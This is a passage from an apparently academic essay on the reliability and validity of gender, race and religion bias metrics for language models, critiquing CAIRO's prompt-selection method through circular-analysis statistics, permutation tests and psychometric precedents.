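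Estimates of reliability can also be too high. The two halves of a test share the same format, so comparing them doesn't reveal errors that the format causes. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, found that these errors can be large. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two fairness benchmarks in 22 formats, with five runs of each. The formats differed only in how they laid out the answer options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For a typical model and question category, format accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation between runs, depending on the score, compared with about 19% expected by chance. These percentages compare the effect of format with random variation between runs of the same model, not with real differences between models. But in the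 categories that Tang and colleagues plotted, models routinely moved through the full range of ranks as the format changed.

The same problem could affect template-based metrics. HolisticBias's gender prompts come from only 26 templates, so splitting the sentences at random would put every template in both halves and make the metric look more reliable than it would be with new templates.

### Ten tests on ten recent models

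The study by Guey and colleagues most directly examines whether bias metrics agree on current models. They converted each test's results to a common scale, on which a positive score means that a model favours men or follows the stereotype, and a negative score that it favours women. The tests largely agreed in detecting bias. On eight of the ten, the average size of the models' scores was clearly above zero. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, detected almost no bias because the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

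The metrics did not agree about which models are more biased. Guey and colleagues ranked the models by the absolute value of their scores, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4 because it refused to take the hiring test. Agreement between the rankings was no better than chance (Kendall's W = 0.07, p = 0.83).

| Test | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes fictional people | +0.57 | 0.39 |
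| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey of workplace opinions | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about named people | 0.00 | none |
| BOLD | Continues a text | −0.04 | none |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | −0.04 | none |
| Hiring | Must choose between equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Must agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

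"None" means that the two halves of the test ranked the models in opposite orders, which Guey and colleagues treat as no reliable signal.

Because the reliabilities are so low, the lack of agreement is weak evidence that the tests measure different things. If all eight measured exactly the same property, applying the ceiling to every pair and counting "none" as zero would give an expected average correlation of about 0.10. W would have had to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.12. Eight tests of a single property would therefore probably not have shown significant agreement either.

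Guey and colleagues added their six weaker models to address this problem, since tests of the same property should agree when the panel of models is more varied. Across six of the eight tests, W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 (p = 0.68) for the six weaker ones alone. The weaker group scored as more biased than the stronger one on only two of the six tests.

Only Marked Personas became fairly reliable on the larger panel, at 0.71. Reliability rose to 0.22 for BiasLab and 0.13 for OpinionQA, while Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had no reliable signal. Even for Marked Personas and BiasLab, these reliabilities limit the observed correlation to about 0.40. The comparison also left out WinoBias and Hiring, the two most reliable tests on the original panel. The control therefore makes it somewhat more plausible that the tests measure different constructs, but it is not a strong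 test of that theory.

The direction of the bias is better evidence. Models favoured women on average in Hiring and BiasLab, where they had to choose between a man and a woman. They followed male stereotypes in free descriptions, in their default reading of pronouns and in the opinion survey. For these five tests, the direction stayed the same in at least 95% of resamplings of the items, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A model may well write stereotyped text and then overcorrect when it has to choose.

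A difference in average direction doesn't have to affect the ranking, however, since moving every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when researchers drop the sign. Mistral Large scored +0.83 on WinoBias and 0.00 on Hiring, while Qwen3-235B scored +0.18 and −0.83, so Mistral Large leans further towards men on both tests. But by distance from neutral alone, Mistral Large is more biased on WinoBias and Qwen is more biased on Hiring. Across the nine models in the published scores, the two tests correlate at about 0.54 with the signs and −0.59 without them. With so few models, neither figure is precise, but the first is close to the ceiling of 0.56.

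When Guey and colleagues ranked the models on all eight tests by signed scores, W rose to 0.21 (p = 0.09). They discount this because it measures agreement about which models lean most towards women, not about which are most biased. The distinction is fair, but the tests may still have more in common than the main result suggests. The distinction also matters for CAIRO, whose toxicity gap ignores which group is treated worse. Two metrics could respond to the same lean in a model and still appear to contradict each other.

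Guey and colleagues repeated the study for two other kinds of bias. On socioeconomic status, the tests again failed to agree (W = 0.10, p = 0.82), and models forced to make a hiring decision chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 cases. On age, the tests agreed more than chance would predict (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but this result is based on seven models and depends on which tests are included. The p-value rises to 0.054 without BBQ and BiasAsker, the two tests that were uninformative on gender, and to 0.14 without BiasAsker and OpinionQA, the two that barely separated the models on age. The second exclusion is easier to defend, because BBQ separated the models well on age. Removing tests also makes real agreement harder to detect, so the age result may be a weak but real signal or a false positive. Guey and colleagues decline to build on it.

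The study has other limits. The researchers estimate that Marked Personas, which has 40 items, would need about 248 to reach a reliability of 0.8. BiasLab, which has 32, would need about 1,000. They rebuilt all ten tests instead of running the original code, and their version of BOLD replaced the original classifiers with a word list. They also created the hiring test and BiasLab, though dropping BiasLab did not change the main result. The low agreement shows that one should not rank similar models with tests of this size, but it is less certain why the tests disagree.

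### Disagreement between closely matched metrics

Other studies have tried to find the cause of disagreement by making the metrics more alike. Berrayana and colleagues matched the nationalities across their three methods, and found just as much disagreement when they tested gender. Flan-T5-XL, an older and smaller model, ranked first when another language model judged the answers and last when a classifier compared their sentiment.

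One possible reason is how the judge rates answers. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL replied, "They are competitive", and the judge gave it 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A Llama model called the obsession "a complex phenomenon" with several causes and got 5, which counted as biased. The answers don't seem to differ in bias enough to justify the scores. For BBQ, Berrayana and colleagues used accuracy, which Desai and colleagues found to follow reasoning ability. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a quirk of the judge, and some from BBQ accuracy partly measuring reasoning ability rather than bias. The study can't separate these causes because it compared only five models, and did so by eye.

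Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, went further and kept the definition of bias fixed. They took stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey and measured each in two ways. The first checks whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than the same sentence about a majority group. The second has the model judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "Riley is just confused" follows from "Riley is nonbinary". An unbiased model should answer that Riley being nonbinary gives no information about whether Riley is just confused.

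Felkner and colleagues tried eight formulas for turning the second kind of answer into a bias score. None produced scores that correlated well with the first metric; the highest R² (the square of r) was 0.328. Attempts to reduce bias could also appear to work on one metric and backfire on the other. After further training on news articles about the community, one version of BERT's score fell from 70.7 to 58.5 on the probability metric, where 50 is ideal, but rose from 63.2 to 79.5 on the inference metric.

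Part of this disagreement was informative, because the inference metric detected remaining stereotypes in the retrained models, about drug use and about being "unnatural", that the probability metric had largely missed. But part of it looks like noise. Both metrics were sensitive to incidental choices, such as whether the comparison sentence used "straight" or "cis", and only 5 of the 28 pairs of inference formulas had an R² above 0.5. The highest, 0.955, was between two formulas that differ mainly in how they weight the same two probabilities, so their agreement is no evidence that either measures bias. The models were also small and old, and Felkner and colleagues had to train each one further before it could do the inference task, so the two metrics were not applied to quite the same models.

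*Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied seven bias metrics to eight models and nine collections of text. Metrics of the same general type often behaved independently of one another. In particular, HONEST was independent of metrics based on toxicity. This matters for CAIRO, which replaces HONEST's word count with a toxicity score before it looks for agreement. If the two scores are independent, high agreement between HolisticBias and the rescored HONEST prompts reveals little about HONEST as its creators designed it. The paper also found that DeepSeek models reversed the bias rankings of most other models, so a panel's results may depend on which model families it includes.

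### When disagreement is noise and when it is information

Disagreement between metrics can be noise that a larger or better sample of prompts would remove, or it can reflect real differences in how models behave, such as the difference between what a model writes freely and what it chooses under pressure. A correlation alone doesn't show which. With their original prompts, HolisticBias and HONEST correlated at 0.30 on gender. If each had a reliability of 0.35, the highest correlation to expect between their scores would be 0.35, and dividing 0.30 by that ceiling gives an estimated correlation of 0.86 between the true values. The metrics would then be measuring nearly the same thing, but with a lot of noise. If each had a reliability of 0.90, the estimate would be 0.33, and the low correlation would mostly reflect that the metrics measure different things.

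Where the reliabilities are uncertain, other clues can help tell noise from real differences. Noise should have no pattern and should shrink as researchers average over more prompts and wordings. Real differences should remain after averaging and line up with something identifiable, as the direction of bias did with test format in Guey and colleagues' study, and as the stereotypes about drug use did in Felkner and colleagues' study. A consistent pattern isn't conclusive, since a biased classifier also makes consistent errors, but it gives researchers something specific to check.

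For HolisticBias and HONEST, the evidence leans towards the disagreement being informative rather than noise. Averaging over rewordings did not raise the correlation, and the two metrics cover largely different groups. A direct check would be fairly easy because it needs no new prompts. Researchers could divide each metric's templates into two halves, score the panel on each half, and calculate the ceiling on the correlation before they reword anything. If 0.30 is close to the ceiling, the sensible remedy would be to add more templates. If it is far below, the next step would be to find out which groups or kinds of sentence the metrics disagree about.

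## How much agreement a search can produce by chance

Even if two metrics were unrelated, some combinations of their prompts would produce scores that agree by chance. A researcher who tries enough combinations will find them and can report a high correlation. This is circular selection, which means choosing data because they show an effect and then reporting the size of the effect in the same data.

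Suppose the true correlation between two metrics is 0.3 whichever prompt subsets a researcher uses. With only ten models, the observed correlations will scatter widely around 0.3, and the highest will almost certainly exceed it by chance. Picking that pair of subsets is fine, but its observed correlation is then a biased estimate of the true one.

*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) separates two goals that this problem affects differently. One is to find out whether an effect exists anywhere in a large set of data. Researchers who run many tests can guard against false alarms by setting a stricter threshold. The other is to estimate how large the effect is, and a stricter threshold makes that estimate worse because only the luckiest results pass it. CAIRO's headline result is an estimate of this second kind, since Zayed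 and colleagues chose prompts by the correlation they produced between fairness metrics and then reported that correlation.

### Precedents in psychology and brain imaging

Vul and Pashler (2012), in *Voodoo and circularity errors*, cite a warning from the psychologist Edward Cureton's 1950 paper, "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". Cureton warned against using the same data both to choose a test's items and to measure how well the finished test predicts an outcome. He called the resulting estimates "baloney". CAIRO has much the same structure, with prompt versions in place of test items and the other metric in place of the outcome.

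The best-known dispute about circular selection concerns brain imaging. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) questioned reported correlations as high as 0.96 between a personality measure and activity in one part of the brain. Both measurements are noisy, and Vul and colleagues estimated that the noise should have kept the expected correlation below about 0.74. A brain scan divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels, so they asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had chosen which voxels to report. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data.

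To show the effect, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments with random numbers, each with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels. The voxels that passed a threshold of p < 0.01 had a very high average correlation with a personality score that was also random, and the scatterplot looked convincing. They also compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 stocks and other securities over ten trading days. The securities that passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature. CAIRO's search has similar proportions, since it compares ten models and there are 3,003 ways to choose five rewordings for one metric. CAIRO also searches through the other metric's rewordings.

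In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find regions with reliable correlations. According to Lindquist and Gelman's *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, Lieberman and colleagues accepted that the reported correlations were too high but thought the excess was smaller than Vul and colleagues feared. They added that the searches were not meant to estimate the size of a correlation. Lindquist and Gelman, both statisticians, agreed that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but called the reported values "radically inflated".

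The argument that circular selection inflates correlations only modestly compared the average correlation obtained with it to the average obtained without it. Vul and colleagues rejected this comparison in *Reply to comments* (2009) because the inflation in any one study depends on the true effect and the noise, which are unknown. They knew of only one study that had been reanalysed without circular selection, which lowered its correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56 and the explained variation from 66% to 31%. They also searched the published literature for signs that researchers treated such correlations as mere by-products of a search, and found several who had presented them as evidence of unusually strong relationships.

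Both sides contributed to the article by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, but some disagreement remained. Thomas Nichols points out that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows, while Edward Vul considers circular estimates meaningless because the size of the bias is unknown. Both points apply to CAIRO. If HolisticBias and BOLD really agree almost perfectly on some prompts, selection has exaggerated their agreement only a little, but we can't tell from the selected correlation whether they do.

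The defence that the search only locates an effect is harder to use for CAIRO. Zayed and colleagues present the rise from 0.30 to 0.90 as evidence that the method made the metrics more reliable. It would not be evidence of that if the aim were only to find prompts on which the metrics agree, because 0.90 would then merely describe the prompts that were found.

*Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* (Fiedler, 2011) extends the criticism from voxels to experimental materials, which are closer to prompts. A well-known study found that people think more English words begin with "k" than have it as their third letter, although the reverse is true. When other researchers repeated the study with more letters, most of the letters did not support the finding. Fiedler thinks experimenters imagine how people will respond to candidate materials and naturally prefer those that work, and he doesn't accuse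 the original researchers of cheating. On this view, a metric's original prompts may also be a favourable selection, although their designers would have been looking for prompts that reveal bias, not for agreement with another metric.

### The best of many tries

For ten models the danger is easy to calculate. If two metrics are unrelated and their scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that r exceeds a positive value c is

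P(r > c) = 1/2 − (35/32) × (c − c³ + 3c⁵/5 − c⁷/7)

For c = 0.9 this gives about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,200. (The usual p-value for r = 0.90 is 0.0004, twice as large, because it also counts correlations below −0.9.) If a researcher makes N independent tries, each with probability p of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to the two correlations that CAIRO achieved.

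| Independent tries | Median of the best r | Chance that the best r exceeds 0.90 | Chance that it exceeds 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 0.74 | 2% | 0.003% |
| 3,003 | 0.90 | 44% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 86% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 9,018,009 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The number of tries in the last row is the number of pairs of subsets when each metric has five rewordings. A 50% chance of passing 0.90 by luck takes about 3,600 independent tries, while the same chance of passing 0.98 takes about two million. On these figures, CAIRO's religion result is much harder to attribute to luck than its gender result.

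These numbers illustrate the danger but do not estimate it for CAIRO, because prompt subsets overlap and so are not independent tries. All nine million pairs come from just 320 scores, one for each of ten models on each of 16 versions of two metrics. Every subset contains the original prompts, and two random subsets of six versions share 2.67 versions on average.

How alike the subsets are depends on how much the wording matters. Let s be the share of the variation between models that stays the same in every version, and suppose that the rest is independent from one version to the next. If a subset's score is an average of six versions, two subsets with m versions in common correlate at

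[ s + (1 − s) × m/36 ] / [ s + (1 − s)/6 ]

If nothing is stable (s = 0), two typical subsets correlate at 0.44, so a search has many different results to choose from. The correlation rises to 0.92 at s = 0.5 and 0.99 at s = 0.9, where nearly all subsets give much the same result and even millions of them amount to few independent tries. A search can therefore produce the most agreement by chance when the metrics are least stable, which is also when a researcher is most likely to want to run one.

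The number of models matters even more than the number of tries. With 20 models instead of ten, the chance that one try exceeds 0.90 falls from 1 in 5,200 to about 1 in 30 million. Brain-imaging studies show the same dependence on sample size: Vul and colleagues found that those reporting correlations of 0.8 had 12 subjects on average and never more than 16.

The ten models in CAIRO's panel also provide less information than ten independent models would, because they come from only five families, some of which are related. EleutherAI made six of the ten, the Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, and trained them all on the same collection of text, the Pile. If the panel carried only as much information as five unrelated models, the chance that one try exceeds 0.90 would be 1.9%, about a hundred times higher than with ten. In 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one exceeding 0.90 would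 then be 85%, and the chance of at least one exceeding 0.98 would be 16%. Five is a pessimistic guess, since models of different sizes in one family do differ, but the calculation depends heavily on whether related models are treated as separate data points.

### Perfect agreement from free weights

If researchers could give each prompt version any weight they liked, they would not need luck at all. They could generally reach a correlation of exactly 1, even with meaningless scores. An invented example with three models and two versions of one metric shows why:

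| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Version 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Version 1 + 2 × version 2 | 7 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the other metric gives the three models scores of 4, 1 and 7. The weighted sum in the last row is 3 points higher for every model, so the correlation is 1. If the other metric had given 5, 5 and 2, the weights −2 and −1 would have produced −5, −5 and −14, which correlate perfectly with those scores too. A weighted sum of two versions can correlate perfectly with any scores for three models, as long as the versions are not themselves perfectly correlated.

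The same holds for larger panels. A correlation ignores the average level of the scores, so ten models leave nine numbers to match, and nine freely weighted versions can generally match them exactly. Fifteen versions of a metric are therefore generally more than enough to match any set of scores, even one based on the alphabetical order of the models' names. If both metrics have free weights, five versions of each are usually enough to make the metrics agree perfectly, because two sets of five directions in a nine-dimensional space must have at least one direction in common. Statisticians call this overfitting, which happens when a formula has so many adjustable parts that it can fit any data.

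CAIRO either includes a rewording or leaves it out, and presumably counts the included ones equally instead of giving each a free weight. This rules out negative weights, which would treat a model as less biased for showing a larger gap, and it generally prevents a perfect fit. But 15 rewordings still allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets per metric, or about 1.07 billion pairs of subsets. If both metrics must use the same number of rewordings, about 155 million pairs remain. How close these pairs can come to a perfect fit depends on how differently the 15 rewordings rank the models, which Zayed and colleagues do not report.

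### Signs of chance in CAIRO's results

The original correlations behind both headline results are compatible with no relationship between the metrics or with a fairly strong one. With ten models, two unrelated metrics would reach a correlation of 0.30 or more about 20% of the time and 0.18 or more about 31% of the time. For gender, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.78.

The average correlation over all subsets of a given size is a better guide because it involves no selection. In Zayed and colleagues' results, this average stayed flat as the subsets grew, so the gain came from leaving out some rewordings rather than from averaging out noise. Selecting among chance differences would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference between good and bad rewordings.

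Lindquist and Gelman suggest pulling every observed correlation towards the average of them all, and pulling harder when the data are noisier, rather than reporting the highest correlation as it stands. Suppose that the average for gender is 0.30 and that the true correlations of different pairs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.20 on Fisher's z scale, which makes the errors in correlations roughly equal in size. An observed 0.90 from ten models would then shrink to 0.51, or only to 0.71 if the standard deviation were 0.38. Nobody knows the true standard deviation for CAIRO, and Lindquist and Gelman acknowledge that the simple version of their model wrongly treats the measurements as independent.

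The search failed with HolisticBias and BOLD on gender and race, which is evidence that chance isn't the whole explanation for its successes. Circular brain studies also reported some low correlations, but Vul and colleagues traced at least some of those to uneven selection. In one study of jealousy, the researchers used only the men's data to pick a brain region whose activity correlated with jealousy (r = 0.88), and then found no correlation there in women (−0.03). Uneven selection doesn't explain CAIRO's failures, because CAIRO applied the same search to them as to its successes.

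There is another possible explanation for the failures, however. HolisticBias, with its tens of thousands of prompts, took part in all four comparisons, but the size of the other metric's prompt set varied a great deal:

| Comparison with HolisticBias | Best correlation | Other metric's prompts | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, religion | 0.98 | 639 for 7 groups | about 90 |
| HONEST, gender | 0.90 | 1,800 for 5 groups | about 360 |
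| BOLD, gender | not high | 3,200 for 2 groups | about 1,600 |
| BOLD, race | not high | 7,657 for 4 groups | about 1,900 |

The search did best where the other metric had the fewest prompts per group. Scores from few prompts are noisier and probably move more from one rewording to the next, which gives a search more variation to select from. The size of the prompt set fits all four cases, while a lack of overlap between the groups explains the race result poorly. But with only four cases, the two successes would fall on the two smallest values one time in six even if success had nothing to do with prompts per group.

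Correcting the p-values does not settle the matter either. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Multiplying 0.0009 or 0.00006 by nine million gives a number far above 1, so neither result remains significant. To be significant after the correction, r would have to exceed about 0.993. But the correction is too strict when tests overlap. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point this out for neighbouring voxels, which tend to have similar activity, and the same applies to prompt subsets that share most of their rewordings.

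### Rerunning the search on shuffled models

A permutation test takes the overlap into account without anyone having to estimate it. In the article by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, Russell Poldrack recommends checking an analysis on data in which the effect cannot exist, for example by randomly reassigning the outcome among the subjects. For CAIRO, a researcher would reassign one metric's scores among the models:

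1. Collect the scores of all ten models on all 16 versions of both metrics.
2. Shuffle the model labels on the second metric, moving each model's 16 scores together. GPT-J's HolisticBias scores might now stand beside OPT 350M's BOLD scores.
3. Run the entire search again and record the best correlation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Count the shuffles whose best correlation is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

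Shuffling breaks any link between the metrics but leaves everything else in place, including outlying models and the similarity between rewordings, so the search has the same freedom as before. The researcher must repeat the whole search after each shuffle. If she shuffled the labels but kept the subsets that CAIRO had already chosen, she would be testing them as if she had picked them in advance. The test takes little compute because the language models do not have to run again.

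The four-model example used earlier to explain CAIRO's search has only 24 ways to pair the models' scores on one metric with their scores on the other, so all of them can be tested. The median of the best correlations found for each pairing is 0.58, so the search typically finds fairly strong agreement even between unrelated scores. Three of the 24 pairings, including the real one, reach the original best of 0.93, which gives a p-value of 3/24, or 0.125.

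If many of the shuffled searches on CAIRO's data reached 0.90, the selected correlation for gender would not be evidence that HolisticBias and HONEST have anything in common. The prompts might still be good, but their agreement wouldn't show it. If the median shuffled search reached 0.80, the search would produce most of the rise from 0.30 to 0.90 even with unrelated scores.

If almost none of the shuffled searches came close to 0.90, the two metrics would very probably share something across these ten models, but their true correlation could still be lower than 0.90. Shuffling removes all of the relationship between the metrics, including whatever part of the original 0.30 was real, so a modest true correlation could pass the test if an extensive search inflated it. The test also would not show what the metrics share, which could be a flaw in the toxicity classifier they both use. To estimate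 the size of the correlation, researchers need models that were not used in the search. A result found by searching can fail this kind of check. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* searched half of its data for correlations between brain volume and political views, and a link with the anterior cingulate cortex did not reappear in the other half.

Related models make the permutation test too lenient. If the three Pythia models have similar scores on both metrics, they act almost like a single data point in the real correlation, but shuffling breaks up the group and makes high correlations rarer in the shuffled data than they should be. A stricter test would average the scores within each of the five families and shuffle the families. Five families can be arranged in only 120 ways, so the p-value could never fall below 1/120, or about 0.008. A search over five data points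 would also often find a nearly perfect correlation by chance. A panel of ten models from five families may be too small to show whether a search this large has found more than chance agreement.

A researcher can also run the search against a target that has nothing to do with bias. Vul and Pashler describe a brain-imaging study that reported stable preferences in individual voxels of regions that respond to faces. Critics applied the same analysis to voxels from the nasal cavity and found similar preferences. For CAIRO, a researcher could search for the subset of BOLD rewordings whose scores agree best with the alphabetical order of the ten models. A correlation near 0.9 would show how easily the choice of rewordings can make BOLD's scores match an arbitrary target. Because this search selects subsets for only one metric, it would understate how much agreement the full search can produce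 by chance.

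## What is lost when disagreeing prompts are dropped

Selecting prompts that make two metrics agree could make the metrics worse measures of bias, because those prompts may cover only part of what the metrics are supposed to measure. This could happen even if the agreement passes every check for chance and is just as close on new models.

### Perfect agreement on a third of the construct

In a simple example, bias has three parts, A, B and C, such as hostility towards three different groups. They vary independently across models, each with a variance of 1, and the target is their average, (A + B + C)/3. Half of metric 1's prompts measure A and half measure B, so its score is (A + B)/2. Metric 2 covers A and C in the same way, so its score is (A + C)/2. To exclude chance, the example assumes noiseless scores and a very large panel of models.

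The two metrics have only A in common. Their covariance is 1/4 and each has a variance of 1/2, so they correlate at (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5. Each metric's covariance with the target is 1/3, and the target's variance is also 1/3, so each correlates with the target at

(1/3) / √(1/2 × 1/3) = 0.82

If a researcher drops the prompts for B and C, which make the metrics disagree, both metrics measure only A and correlate at 1.0. But each metric's correlation with the target falls to (1/3)/√(1 × 1/3) = 0.58, so each explains a third of the variation in overall bias instead of two thirds. Keeping all the prompts and averaging the two metrics would have given (2A + B + C)/4, which correlates with the target at 0.94.

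A milder selection has a milder version of the same effect. If a share w of each metric's prompts measures A, the metrics correlate at w²/(w² + (1 − w)²):

| Share of prompts that measure A | Metrics with each other | Each metric with the target | Average of both with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 3/4 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

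In this example, the best combined score comes from metrics that correlate at only 0.20. Zayed and colleagues hoped to combine metrics once they agreed, but when the metrics correlate at 0.90, adding the second one raises the correlation with the target only from 0.73 to 0.75.

The loss depends on how strongly the parts of bias correlate with each other. If each pair correlated at 0.5, the A prompts alone would correlate with the target at 0.82, rising to 0.97 if each pair correlated at 0.9. Keeping only the A prompts would then lose little, because a model hostile to one group would usually be hostile to the others too. Nobody has measured these correlations for the prompts in CAIRO.

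### The attenuation paradox

Beyond some point, a test can become less valid as its questions agree better and its reliability rises. The psychologist Jane Loevinger pointed this out in 1954 and named it the attenuation paradox. It is a paradox because the usual formula for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by noise, suggests that a more reliable test can only be more valid.

Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the paradox to papers from the 1940s by Gulliksen and Tucker. Tucker considered a test made of equally difficult questions that people either pass or fail. If the questions correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one passes them all. The test is then perfectly consistent, but it can only sort people into two groups, those who score zero and those who get full marks.

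The effect can be calculated for a test of 100 questions, each of which half the population would pass, assuming that ability follows a normal distribution. When the questions correlate with one another at 0.06, the test's validity, meaning the correlation between total score and ability, is 0.93. Validity peaks at about 0.97 when the questions correlate at about 0.23, then falls to 0.95 at a correlation of 0.44 and to 0.80 when they correlate perfectly. All 100 questions measure the same ability throughout, so lost content does not explain the drop.

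The statistician Frederic Lord replied in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954) that an ordinary correlation is the wrong statistic here because the relationship between score and ability is curved. With a suitable coefficient, the paradox still occurs, but over a smaller range. He also thought people greatly exaggerated how often it arises in real achievement and aptitude tests. The figures above fit his view, since validity changes little until the questions correlate very highly.

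The paradox in this strict sense is probably a minor problem for bias metrics. It would require prompts so alike that each model produced toxic text on all of them or on none, but toxicity ratings are graded and continuations vary between prompts.

Later psychologists also use Loevinger's term for a different problem, in which questions chosen for their high correlations cover too little of the construct. *Constructing Validity* (Clark and Watson, 1995) uses it this way in warning that the items most strongly related to a construct may be largely redundant. Lord's reassurance doesn't cover this second problem, which is the one in the three-part example. The scores there are continuous, and the metrics lose validity only because they stop measuring B and C.

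### What selection for consistency does to a test

*The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues, 2022) shows that selecting questions for consistency can remove whole topics from a test. An algorithm assembled three 75-question tests from 241 health questions that 520 people had answered in a quiz app. One test was built for consistency, one for coverage and one for a balance of the two. In the test built for consistency, 12 of the 15 questions about healthy behaviour were on nutrition, several of them with the answer "vitamin C", and none were on drug use or personal hygiene.

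The version built for coverage kept those topics, but its consistency on healthy behaviour was 0.36, compared with 0.69. The balanced version reached 0.66 with a somewhat wider range of questions, although most still concerned nutrition. It worked less well for questions about illness, where consistency fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Steger and colleagues had no outside measure of health knowledge, so their experiment shows that the content narrowed but not how much this reduced accuracy.

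Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, did have an outside standard. They had the answers of 242 patients to ten questions about depression, and a diagnosis for each patient from a clinical interview. They chose five of the ten questions in two ways:

| Five questions chosen for | Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) | Correlation with diagnosis |
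|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one another | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Agreement with the diagnosis | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Only one question appeared in both sets. The second set included the question that correlated least with the others, presumably because it measured something they didn't. Some of the advantage may be luck, since Smits and colleagues used the same patients to choose the second set and to test it. But there are only 252 ways to choose five questions from ten, so they had far fewer opportunities than CAIRO to find a set that did well by luck.

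Smits and colleagues also describe a bank of depression questions whose developers excluded physical symptoms, such as loss of appetite, because they did not fit the statistical model. Loss of appetite is a symptom of depression whether or not it correlates well with the other symptoms. Older questionnaires designed by experts were better at detecting changes in patients' condition.

Clifton (2020), in *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions*, attributes these trade-offs to systematic error that questions share. Shared error makes questions agree, so selecting for agreement can favour it. A search like CAIRO's has the same weakness because it rewards whatever two metrics have in common, including a flaw in their toxicity classifier, and penalises whatever only one of them measures, including real bias. Clifton thinks researchers usually sacrifice validity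 for reliability even though they consider validity more important, and wants reviewers to make them declare their priorities.

*Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, divides scale development into three stages. Researchers should define everything the construct includes, write a pool of questions that covers all of it, and only then select questions statistically. According to the article's preprint, scales become redundant and narrow because researchers traditionally favor internal consistency at the last stage. It proposes selecting questions for coverage and for the right pattern of correlations with other measures instead.

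CAIRO starts from metrics whose designers went through the first two stages separately and chose different groups to include. Rewording adds versions of the same sentences but no new groups. Clark and Watson write that statistical analysis can identify weak items but is "powerless to detect content that should have been included".

### Which groups and meanings disappear

CAIRO always keeps the original prompts, so it cannot drop the B and C prompts as completely as the researcher in the example did. Content is more likely to be lost when researchers match the groups that two metrics cover. Zayed and colleagues report that this matching leads to higher correlations.

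Matching usually means keeping only the groups that both metrics include. For religion, HolisticBias would lose its "spiritual" and "agnostic" groups, because BOLD has neither. A third metric that covered only Christians, Muslims and Jews would also remove Buddhists, Hindus, Sikhs and atheists. For race, matching HolisticBias to BOLD would remove Alaska Native, Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Each additional metric can only shorten the list, starting with the groups that the fewest designers thought to include.

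For gender, a version of HolisticBias that matched BOLD would compare only men and women. Suppose one model's continuations have a toxicity of 2% for men, 2% for women and 10% for non-binary people, while another's have 2%, 4% and 3%. With all three groups, the toxicity gap (the sum of each group's distance from the mean) is 10.7 points for the first model and 2 points for the second. Without non-binary people, the first model's gap falls to zero and the second's stays at 2 points, so the first model looks fairer even though it treats non-binary people far worse than anyone else.

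HolisticBias and HONEST would be harder to match, since "queer" is the only label they share and measuring a gap requires at least two groups. Researchers could merge HONEST's "female" and "male" to match HolisticBias's "binary", but the merged metric could no longer detect a difference between women and men.

Matching still helps diagnose why two metrics disagree. If they disagree even on the same groups, the choice of groups can't be the whole reason. But replacing the full version with the matched one does harm, because developers will then try to improve a score that ignores the missing groups. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) similarly argues that knowledge benchmarks which overlook marginalised people encourage developers to serve a privileged few.

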